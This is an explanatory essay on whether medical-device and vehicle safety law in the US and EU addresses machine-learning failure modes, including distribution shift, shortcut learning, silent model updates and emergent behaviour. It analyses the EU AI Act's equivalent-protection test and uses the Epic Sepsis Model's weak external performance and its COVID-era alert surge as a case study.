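# Do medical device and vehicle safety rules cover the ways machine learning fails?

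## How devices and vehicles are approved, and four ways machine learning fails

Medical devices and road vehicles had safety laws decades before they contained machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A sectoral regime is the body of law, guidance and standards that governs one class of product. The regimes for devices and vehicles were developed for hardware such as pacemakers and brakes, which can wear out, break or be badly made. Machine learning models fail in other ways, often while working exactly as their makers built them.

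Governments that write general AI rules have to decide how to treat products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and vehicles. One option is to leave those products under the existing rules, on the ground that these protect people at least as well as AI-specific rules would. This is the claim of equivalent protection, and since July 2026 it has also been a legal test in the EU's AI Act. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how these products get to market and how the models inside them fail.

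### How a medical device reaches the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices under a system Congress created in 1976. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three classes of device, based on risk. With some exemptions, makers in every class must register with the agency, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and label the device properly. They can then sell most of the lowest-risk products, such as elastic bandages, without any review. Class III, the highest-risk class, covers devices that sustain life, are implanted, or could otherwise pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

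Some class I devices and most class II devices need 510(k) clearance. To get it, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale, in intended use, technology and, where needed, test performance. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker requests a De Novo classification and shows that the ordinary controls, plus any special ones for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes 510(k) review as comparative, whereas premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness.

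The FDA authorises nearly all AI-enabled devices by comparing them with an existing device. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Even De Novo grants tend to lead to more comparisons, as 22 of the 40 created product codes under which the FDA later issued 181 clearances. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About a quarter of the list is imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Alshahrani points out that users may not easily see that this equipment has an AI component.

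A 510(k) decision rests on a comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate, but the FDA maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every such decision. It notes that the average submission now runs to over 1,000 pages, that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are recalled in its two more serious categories, and that it has ended the use of 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, most of them since 2012. However, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from one predicate to the next. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness.

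Neither the recall rate nor the trial count is conclusive. The recall rate covers all 510(k) devices, most of which contain no machine learning, and a recall happens only after someone notices a fault. The trial count relied on trial numbers listed in the FDA's summary pages, so it will have missed trials that those pages leave out. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean the oversight was deficient.

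Under the original 2017 text of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, private organisations called notified bodies do most of the checking, and no single agency clears devices. Member states designate these bodies, and a device's maker chooses one and pays its fees. The maker may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal.

How closely a device is checked depends on its risk class, which runs from I through IIa and IIb to III. For most class I devices, the maker itself declares that the product conforms. From class IIa upwards, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system, which covers its procedures for designing, producing and following up its devices. For class III, the notified body also examines the technical file of every device. For class IIa, it can start with the file of one representative device per category,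 and for most of class IIb with one per generic group, but its sampling plan must cover every device before the certificate expires. Certificates last at most five years. After the assessment, the maker may put the CE marking on the device and sell it across the Union.

Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs has a separate provision, and all other software is in class I.

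On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device rules, after an evaluation blamed them for unnecessary costs and for delays in patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission wants to tie Rule 11 more closely to clinical risk, so that software with little effect on patients is not put in a high class. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Software in a lower class would get less outside scrutiny before sale.

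### How a vehicle reaches the market

No American agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards, and makers certify that their own vehicles meet them, a system called self-certification. NHTSA has tested compliance since 1968, but it issues no approval certificates or stickers.

The standards set minimum performance, and a maker can certify only against standards that exist. NHTSA (2020) also restated a long-held position that the agency must follow the standards' test procedures when it tests vehicles itself. Makers do not have to design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it, which matters for vehicles of unusual design.

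The American system enforces vehicle safety mainly after sale, through recalls. The U.S. Code (2023) provides for notices and remedies when a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect, so a car that meets every standard can still need a recall. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a recall completion rate of 67% for 2010 to 2014, which left many defective vehicles on the road. The remedy for a software defect is often just an update, which may not require a visit to a workshop.

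In the EU, a public authority certifies before sale that a type of vehicle meets the requirements, and the maker then builds each vehicle to match the type. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out this process, called type approval, for all new vehicles and their systems and components. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) adds requirements for general safety and for protecting occupants, pedestrians and cyclists.

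Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations. Under a 1958 agreement (full title at EU Monitor), countries adopt uniform technical prescriptions for vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not a party to it. An approval applies to a type as the authority examined it, so it matters a lot which later changes count as changes to the type.

### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

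Statutes and regulations are legally binding, but other parts of a sectoral regime, such as guidance, are not. A maker breaks the law if it sells a class III device without premarket approval, or certifies a car that it knows falls short of a federal standard. Guidance explains how an authority reads the law. The European Commission's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), for instance, helps makers apply Rule 11, but Rule 11 itself determines a product's class. Makers mostly follow guidance anyway, because if they depart from it they have to argue that their own reading of the law is right.

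Standards are technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following them is usually voluntary, and makers do so because it is a convenient way to show that they have met a legal duty. One standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), concerns systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

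A voluntary standard can become binding. The FDA treats conformity with a standard as voluntary unless a regulation incorporates the standard by reference. Makers of class II and III devices, for example, must now comply with the design and development clause of ISO 13485, a quality management standard, because a regulation incorporates it. The European Union's device regulation has a weaker effect. Notified bodies must, where relevant, consider guidance and harmonised standards (those the EU has officially adopted for the purpose), even if the maker does not claim to follow them. So to judge whether a regime covers a subject such as training data, one has to check what happens to a maker that ignores the relevant text, as well as whether that text exists and is sensible.

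### Four ways machine learning fails

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data on which a maker built and tested a model and the data that the model meets in use. Write x for the input, such as a scan or a camera image, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. Then there is a shift whenever

P_train(x,y) ≠ P_use(x,y).

The inputs may change while their relation to the outcome stays the same, so that P(x) differs but P(y|x) does not, as when a model built on clinic photographs of skin lesions starts to receive phone snapshots. The prevalence may change, so that P(y) differs but P(x|y) does not, as when fewer patients have a disease but those who do have it look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, this changes P(y|x) too. Or the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), may itself change, as when a new variant of a virus alters which symptoms point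 to infection. Real shifts usually combine these changes.

Prevalence is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of patients who have a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it flags only 10% of those who do not. The maker tests it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, then sells it to a general hospital where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic, 20% prevalence | Hospital, 2% prevalence |
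|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

In general, with prevalence π, the share of alarms that are true is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The same model is correct for 90% of patients in both the clinic and the hospital, so an audit that tracked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But about five in six alarms in the hospital are false, and staff might reasonably stop paying attention to the alarms.

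Shifts like these could easily happen. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 23 took place only in the United States, and just nine reported any analysis by subgroup. Of the cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant women. Such exclusions can be sensible, but they mean nobody knows how the device performs on the people left out.

A **spurious correlation** is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the development data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, if doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a skin lesion when they suspect cancer, a model trained on their photographs can score well by learning to detect rulers, which is called a shortcut.

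The usual test will not reveal this shortcut, because developers normally test on a randomly chosen part of their own data, and the rulers are in those photographs too. The model has the shortcut from the start, and a distribution shift, such as a move to a clinic that does not use rulers, only exposes it. The shortcut can do harm even without a shift, because the model will tend to miss the cancers that no doctor had yet thought worth measuring.

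**A silent update** is a change to a model, or to a model it depends on, that users or regulators do not hear about or do not review. For example, a company might sell a tool for summarising patient records that runs on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) hosted by another firm. If the host replaces the model with a newer version, the tool's outputs change while its name, label and paperwork stay the same. The new version may well be better on average, but it may also be worse for some group of patients, and the evidence the company collected is about the old version.

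**Emergent behaviour** is behaviour that nobody specified or tested for, and that arises from training or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. For example, two driverless cars might each be built to wait whenever another vehicle seems about to move. Each passes every test on its own, but if they meet at a narrow junction, both may wait indefinitely and block the traffic behind them. Makers cannot easily test for such behaviour because they have to think of a problem before they can write a test for it.

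### How much a clean test record proves

Makers often answer such worries by pointing to a long run of tests without a failure. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after such a run. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

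Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and a hundred put it below about 3%. Nine of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined had fewer than 100 participants, so even if one of them recorded no failures, the device could still fail in more than 3% of patients. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, by driving alone, that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles.

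This is the favourable case, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. A thousand video frames from one drive count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. If the conditions change, the bound applies only to the old ones. Strictly speaking, n returns to zero after an update. Engineers have other grounds for confidence in a small change, such as simulation or rerunning old tests, but their confidence then rests on that evidence, and a regulator would want to see it.

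### Four questions for a sectoral regime

Whether a regime would catch one of these failures in a given product comes down to four questions:

1. Is the product in scope?
2. Must the maker show evidence about this particular failure before sale?
3. Does a change to the product trigger a review?
4. Would anyone notice the failure in use, and correct it?

Scope comes first because even the most careful rule has no effect on a product it doesn't cover, and software is more often near the edge of a regime's scope than a pacemaker is. The question about evidence is whether it addresses a specific failure, since a maker can submit a thousand pages on safety and performance that never address whether the model learned to detect rulers in the images instead of disease.

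The European Union already requires some review of changes to devices. Makers must submit planned changes to an approved design to a notified body for prior approval. It is hard to decide which changes to a model count, and to learn of changes the maker did not make itself. The question about use concerns post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a product's safety once it is on sale. Surveillance works tolerably well for obvious faults, such as a battery fire. But a diagnosis missed because of a model looks much like any other missed diagnosis, so someone has to compare many cases before suspecting the model.

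A safety rule covers a failure only if it is binding and would have caught the failure in practice. A voluntary standard may prevent much harm while every manufacturer follows it, but a manufacturer under commercial pressure can drop it without breaking any law. A binding duty to monitor a product gives little protection against faults that users cannot see if the manufacturer can meet that duty by counting complaints.

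## The EU AI Act's test of equivalent protection for medical devices

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a general law on AI that applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. Most medical devices that contain machine learning are high-risk under the Act, so their makers will have to comply with both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation. In July 2026 the Union created a way to reduce this overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties for a product if the product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

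### Which devices the AI Act covers

Annex I of the AI Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Section A includes the Medical Device Regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. High-risk AI in a Section A product must meet the AI Act's requirements, and the product's ordinary assessment covers them.

Road vehicles and aircraft are in Section B, where very little of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission is meant to add matching requirements to each sector's own rules over time. When it makes new rules on AI safety components for aircraft, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but it has no deadline and does not have to copy them.

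AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is either a safety component or a device itself, and the device requires assessment by a notified body. Software that controls a surgical robot is one example of a safety component, given in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. MDCG 2025-6, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG 2025), which represents the member states, and its counterpart for the AI Act, sets out which devices meet the second condition. AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet it, as do the few class I devices that need a notified body, for instance because they are sterile or take measurements. Other class I devices do not, and neither do devices that a hospital makes for its own use.

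A device's class therefore determines whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which aims to simplify device law, would put some software in lower classes. Software that moved from class IIa to class I would normally no longer need a notified body's assessment or have to meet the high-risk duties. The proposal would also let hospitals transfer their in-house devices in some circumstances, so a model that no outside body has assessed could be used beyond the hospital that built it.

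### What Article 2(13) allows

The test of equivalent protection is in Article 2(13), which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. The Commission may limit a duty in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 if a Section A law provides an "equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limitation does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission can also limit only part of a duty, or limit it only for certain kinds of system.

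The first condition compares a specific AI Act duty with whatever the device law has in its place. On a natural reading, the Commission could not excuse a missing rule on training data by pointing to strong rules on clinical studies. The second condition guards against many small limitations adding up to a large loss of protection. But Article 2(13) gives no method for measuring a level of protection, so much will depend on how the Commission argues each case.

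The Commission must use delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or the Council can block, and adopt them by 2 August 2027. The Official Journal gives this date, as does Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Other summaries mention 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, for example, refers to having the delegated acts in place before 2 August 2028, but that is the day the high-risk duties start to apply to devices.

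Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day, makers might not know until February 2028 which duties they would face that August. The Commission must adopt something by its deadline, but it does not have to find that any particular device rule passes the test.

The Commission cannot use Article 2(13) to limit post-market monitoring (Article 72) or the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43), two duties that matter a great deal for machine learning. It can limit the requirement for automatic logs (Article 12), which would indirectly weaken monitoring because the logs supply much of the data.

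Many devices will not face the AI Act's high-risk duties for years, whatever the Commission decides. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so it will matter whether public hospitals count as public authorities.) The MDCG guidance is out of date here because it treats each unit separately and uses a 2027 start date. The new rule also gives makers a reason to delay significant updates, including those that would retrain an ageing model on data from current patients.

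### How devices stayed in Section A

The Commission wanted a bigger change for devices than it got. Its proposal on device law, COM(2025) 1023 of 16 December 2025, would move medical devices to Section B. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the primary framework, and notified bodies would deal with AI-specific requirements within the ordinary device assessment.

The Digital Omnibus moved faster because some AI Act duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first amendments on 26 March. Negotiators hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The deal they reached in May kept devices in Section A, moved machinery to Section B, and delayed the high-risk duties for devices by a year. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27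 July.

Machinery makers got an exemption, but the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices.

Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text of the device-law revision. If they move medical devices to Section B, Article 2(13) will no longer apply to devices, because it covers only Section A. The Commission would then not have to show that the device rules give equivalent protection before the AI Act's duties stopped applying.

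### The duties side by side

The device rules address the risks of medical software, but according to the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) they "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". This statement is significant because the group represents the governments that run the device system. However, its guidance is not legally binding, and it predates Article 2(13), so the group was not deciding which duties are equivalent.

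| Duty | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation | Can Article 2(13) limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative; makers must look for bias | Clinical data must be reliable and representative of the intended use; no specific rule on training data | Yes |
| Logging | The system must record events automatically throughout its life | Identifiers trace each device through the supply chain; no general rule on event logs | Yes |
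| Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and intervene | General duties on safe design and on errors by users | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including against attacks specific to AI | Accuracy, stability, reliability and IT security | Yes |
| Post-market monitoring | Makers must collect and analyse performance data, including on interaction with other AI systems where relevant | Makers must collect and analyse performance data and report serious incidents and trends | No |
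| Substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any change of purpose, needs a new assessment | A notified body must approve planned changes to an approved design | No |

The device law mostly regulates the finished product rather than the data used to train it. The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which uses evidence from patients to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The AI Act has nothing quite like this, and it is arguably the more important check for patients. But a clinical study may include very few people from a small group, so a good average result can hide poor performance for them. Examining the training data could show, before the device reaches any patients, that the group is missing. MDCG does expect training data to represent the intended patients, for instance by age, sex, ethnicity and location. But the device law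 supports this only through its general rules on documentation and clinical evidence, so I would not expect its data governance to pass a fair test of equivalent protection.

Device law falls short more clearly on logging. The MDCG distinguishes between tracing where a device has gone and tracing how it has functioned, and the law's identifiers only show where it has gone. A manufacturer could use them to find every hospital running a faulty model, but it would need a record of the model's outputs to find the patients who got wrong results.

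Device law comes much closer to equivalent protection on human oversight. It requires device makers to deal with risks in a fixed order, first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and then through information for users. MDCG accepts that human oversight can be one of these measures, but a simple right to intervene would be dangerous in its example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, because stopping the robot during a critical part of an operation could leave the patient at risk. Device law handles this case well. The AI Act is more specific in requiring built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

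The AI Act's duty to provide instructions for use is another good candidate for a limitation. The European Union's device rules already require instructions to cover the intended patients, the device's performance, its remaining risks and, where relevant, its degree of accuracy. But devices in classes I and IIa don't need instructions if people can use them safely without them, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. The Commission could deal with this by limiting the AI Act's duty only for devices that come with full instructions.

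Even where the AI Act applies in full, a particular device may go on sale before anyone outside the company has examined its AI documents. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies will check AI documentation under the same sampling rules as the rest of the technical file. The sampling has to reach every device within the certificate's five-year limit. The European Commission has proposed replacing that limit with periodic reviews, so the final law would need to set another deadline for the sampling.

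### The four failures in the device text

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation does not mention **distribution shift** by name, but some of its general wording applies to it. The regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. It also requires makers to reduce risks from foreseeable environmental conditions. Its examples, such as humidity, temperature and magnetic fields, are hazards for instruments and do not include changes in the patients.

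The best fit is a clause that requires makers of software for mobile devices to design for varying light and noise. It would cover a skin lesion model that does badly on dim phone photographs, but not the same model's move from a specialist clinic to a general hospital where far fewer patients have cancer. A notified body could still ask for evidence on this move under the clinical evaluation, and MDCG says in its guidance that good data should help to manage "dataset drift". But a maker that ignored the guidance could argue that it had met the law.

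The device text does not mention **spurious correlations**, and its general requirements barely cover them. Software must be repeatable and reliable, and makers must limit the harm when one thing goes wrong, which the text calls a "single fault condition". A model that detects rulers instead of cancer is repeatable and has no fault in this sense. A clinical study would expose the shortcut only if it included enough patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The requirement to develop software according to the state of the art may eventually make tests for shortcuts normal, but the law does not mention such tests.

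The AI Act is of limited help here. A data set can be fully representative and still contain rulers, in the same proportion that doctors use them. The duty to look for bias is more relevant, but it concerns biases that may harm people or discriminate against them, and a maker could check its data for age and sex bias without considering rulers. A device rule could therefore match the AI Act and still not cover this failure, which is a weakness of using the Act as the standard.

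The device law addresses **silent updates** more directly than the other three, because it has an explicit rule on changes. The rule works when the maker plans the change, but less well when a foundation model's supplier makes it, because the law covers suppliers mainly through the maker's general quality management duties.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a model supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. In July 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking this duty. The article does not mention updates, but notice of new model versions is an obvious term to include in the agreement. The Commission may also limit this duty, and I think it would be a mistake to do so for devices built on foundation models.

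Both laws also have to separate changes that need review from changes that do not. Under the AI Act, a maker of a system that keeps learning can describe future changes in advance and have them checked in the first assessment. MDCG concluded that device law should also not count these as changes to the certified device. The December proposal would add predetermined change control plans, which the FDA already uses, to device law. It would also create a category of changes that makers could introduce without telling the notified body beforehand. Much would depend on which changes that category includes, since a change can be lawful without being announced.

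The device law covers **emergent behaviour** only in general terms. Makers must reduce the risk of harmful interaction between software and the IT systems around it, and devices meant to work together must do so safely. These rules help with interactions the maker has thought of. For the rest, the device law relies on surveillance after sale. MDCG sees the AI Act's main addition to this surveillance as the duty to look for interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Hospitals and other organisations that use the system must also monitor it and inform the maker where relevant.

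### What surveillance can pick up

The European Union's 2017 device law has stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale than on AI before sale. Makers must actively gather data on a device's performance throughout its life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. Makers of class IIb and III devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk.

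The rule on trends could catch any of the four failures, but only if people recognise the incidents. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of minor fractures, and a change in patients raises this to 13%. Among 1,000 patients with such fractures, the misses rise from about 100 to about 130. The standard deviation of the expected count is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so chance is unlikely to explain 30 extra misses. But if doctors notice and report only one miss in ten, the maker receives about 13 reports where it expected 10. The standard deviation is then about 3, so the rise looks like chance.

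If the hospital logged the model's outputs and compared them with later diagnoses, the maker could see most of the 130 misses. This is one reason to be wary of limiting the logging duty on the grounds that the device law already has good surveillance.

The December proposal would loosen some of these rules. Makers would update their safety reports less often, and would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, no serious deterioration in health and no threat to public health. If this becomes law, the comparison with the AI Act will have to use the weaker rules.

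### The arguments over moving devices out

MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, objects to duplication and points to the infrastructure that makers and notified bodies already have. The objection has considerable merit. A maker of diagnostic software already runs a quality management system, keeps a technical file, evaluates clinical evidence and monitors its product after sale. Under two laws, it may also have to judge the same update against two definitions, a change to an approved device and a substantial modification, and get different answers.

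Delay can harm patients too. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, and the European Commission counts 51 notified bodies for the Medical Device Regulation. The EU has already extended the transition to that regulation because devices might otherwise have disappeared from the market. A notified body that spends time on duplicate paperwork has less time for reviewing new devices or updates that fix dangerous faults.

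The industry could also defend the general wording I have criticised, because a duty to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, without a new law each time, while a detailed rule on today's AI may soon be out of date. That is fair, but general wording works only if assessors interpret it the same way. The Commission's evaluation found that national authorities and notified bodies do not apply the device rules consistently enough. One notified body might ask for a test for shortcuts while another accepts a good average score.

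TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, opposes taking devices out of the AI Act's direct reach. The best argument against doing so is that the two laws mostly serve different purposes. The recitals of the EU's amending regulation describe the AI Act as adding to product laws "without duplicating them", and list bias and unpredictable model behaviour among the risks it addresses. The Act also requires notified bodies to prove their competence for specific types of AI, such as image-processing systems or generative AI. Bodies that already assess devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply. If devices moved to Section B, this check would not apply to those bodies unless the device law added its own.

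Both sides have money at stake, since makers would save on compliance and testing companies sell assessments. The testing companies may have less at stake than it seems, because devices in class IIa and above would go to a notified body either way. Not all of them sound alarmed about closer integration. The notified body DNV told Medical Device Network that harmonising the two laws was a "real opportunity" to streamline assessments, although it warned that capacity was already stretched.

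Makers can avoid much of the duplication while still meeting every duty. The AI Act already lets them build its risk management, testing and documentation into the systems they keep for the device law, and the Commission has to publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. There is a reasonable case for limiting the Act's duties on instructions and parts of human oversight, where the device law has similar requirements, but a weak one for limiting those on training data, logs and information from model suppliers. Moving medical devices to Section B could still be defensible if Parliament and the Council required matching requirements to apply under the device law by a fixed date, as they did for machinery.

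## The Epic sepsis model and changing patient populations

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used machine learning models in medicine, reached hundreds of American hospitals without FDA review. It performed much worse in an outside test than its maker had reported, and its alerts surged when COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients.

### What the model did

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure early on that a patient has sepsis. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model to warn them sooner. The company's electronic health records were in use at 56% of American hospitals and health systems in 2021. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model using data from three health systems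 between 2013 and 2015.

The model ran inside the health record. Every 15 minutes it turned data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders into a score from 0 to 100. If the score passed the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerted a nurse or doctor.

The original version was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of sepsis from inputs x₁ to xₖ:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

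Each weight β sets how much an input, such as temperature, raises or lowers the estimate. Epic fitted the weights once and left them fixed, so a fever had the same weight in 2020 as in the development data.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers used a definition of sepsis close to Medicare's and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

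The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

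At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so for every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would catch about 22 sepsis cases among roughly 180 flagged and miss nearly 50.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC measures performance across all thresholds.

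Epic also calculated that the model would have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but those patients were only about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study.

### The surge in alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

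| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. But cancellations alone cannot explain a share of 21%. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

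These figures show that staff had more alerts to handle, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Many of the new patients were very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But even a correct alert could be of little use, because hospitals had mostly designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

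Michigan's pause is the only one the study documents. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* describes a wider reaction over the years, with doctors ignoring the model's alerts or hospitals turning them off.

### Changing patients, a weak model or a different definition

The pandemic changed the distribution of inputs, P(x), as hospitals filled with feverish patients who were short of breath. It probably also changed P(y|x), the relation between the inputs and sepsis. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) points out that fever and sepsis are related differently in people with COVID-19 than in most patients in the training data. A model with fixed weights cannot adjust to this.

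COVID-19 cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, though, because the Michigan data end in October 2019. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise guide to who had sepsis. In another hospital study, Cull and colleagues used diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, according to the review of earlier work in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

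Another weakness, which Epic's definition would have hidden, was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by following their suspicions without giving a useful early warning. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

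The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This is a distribution shift between places rather than over time, so a hospital could face it on the day it switched the model on.

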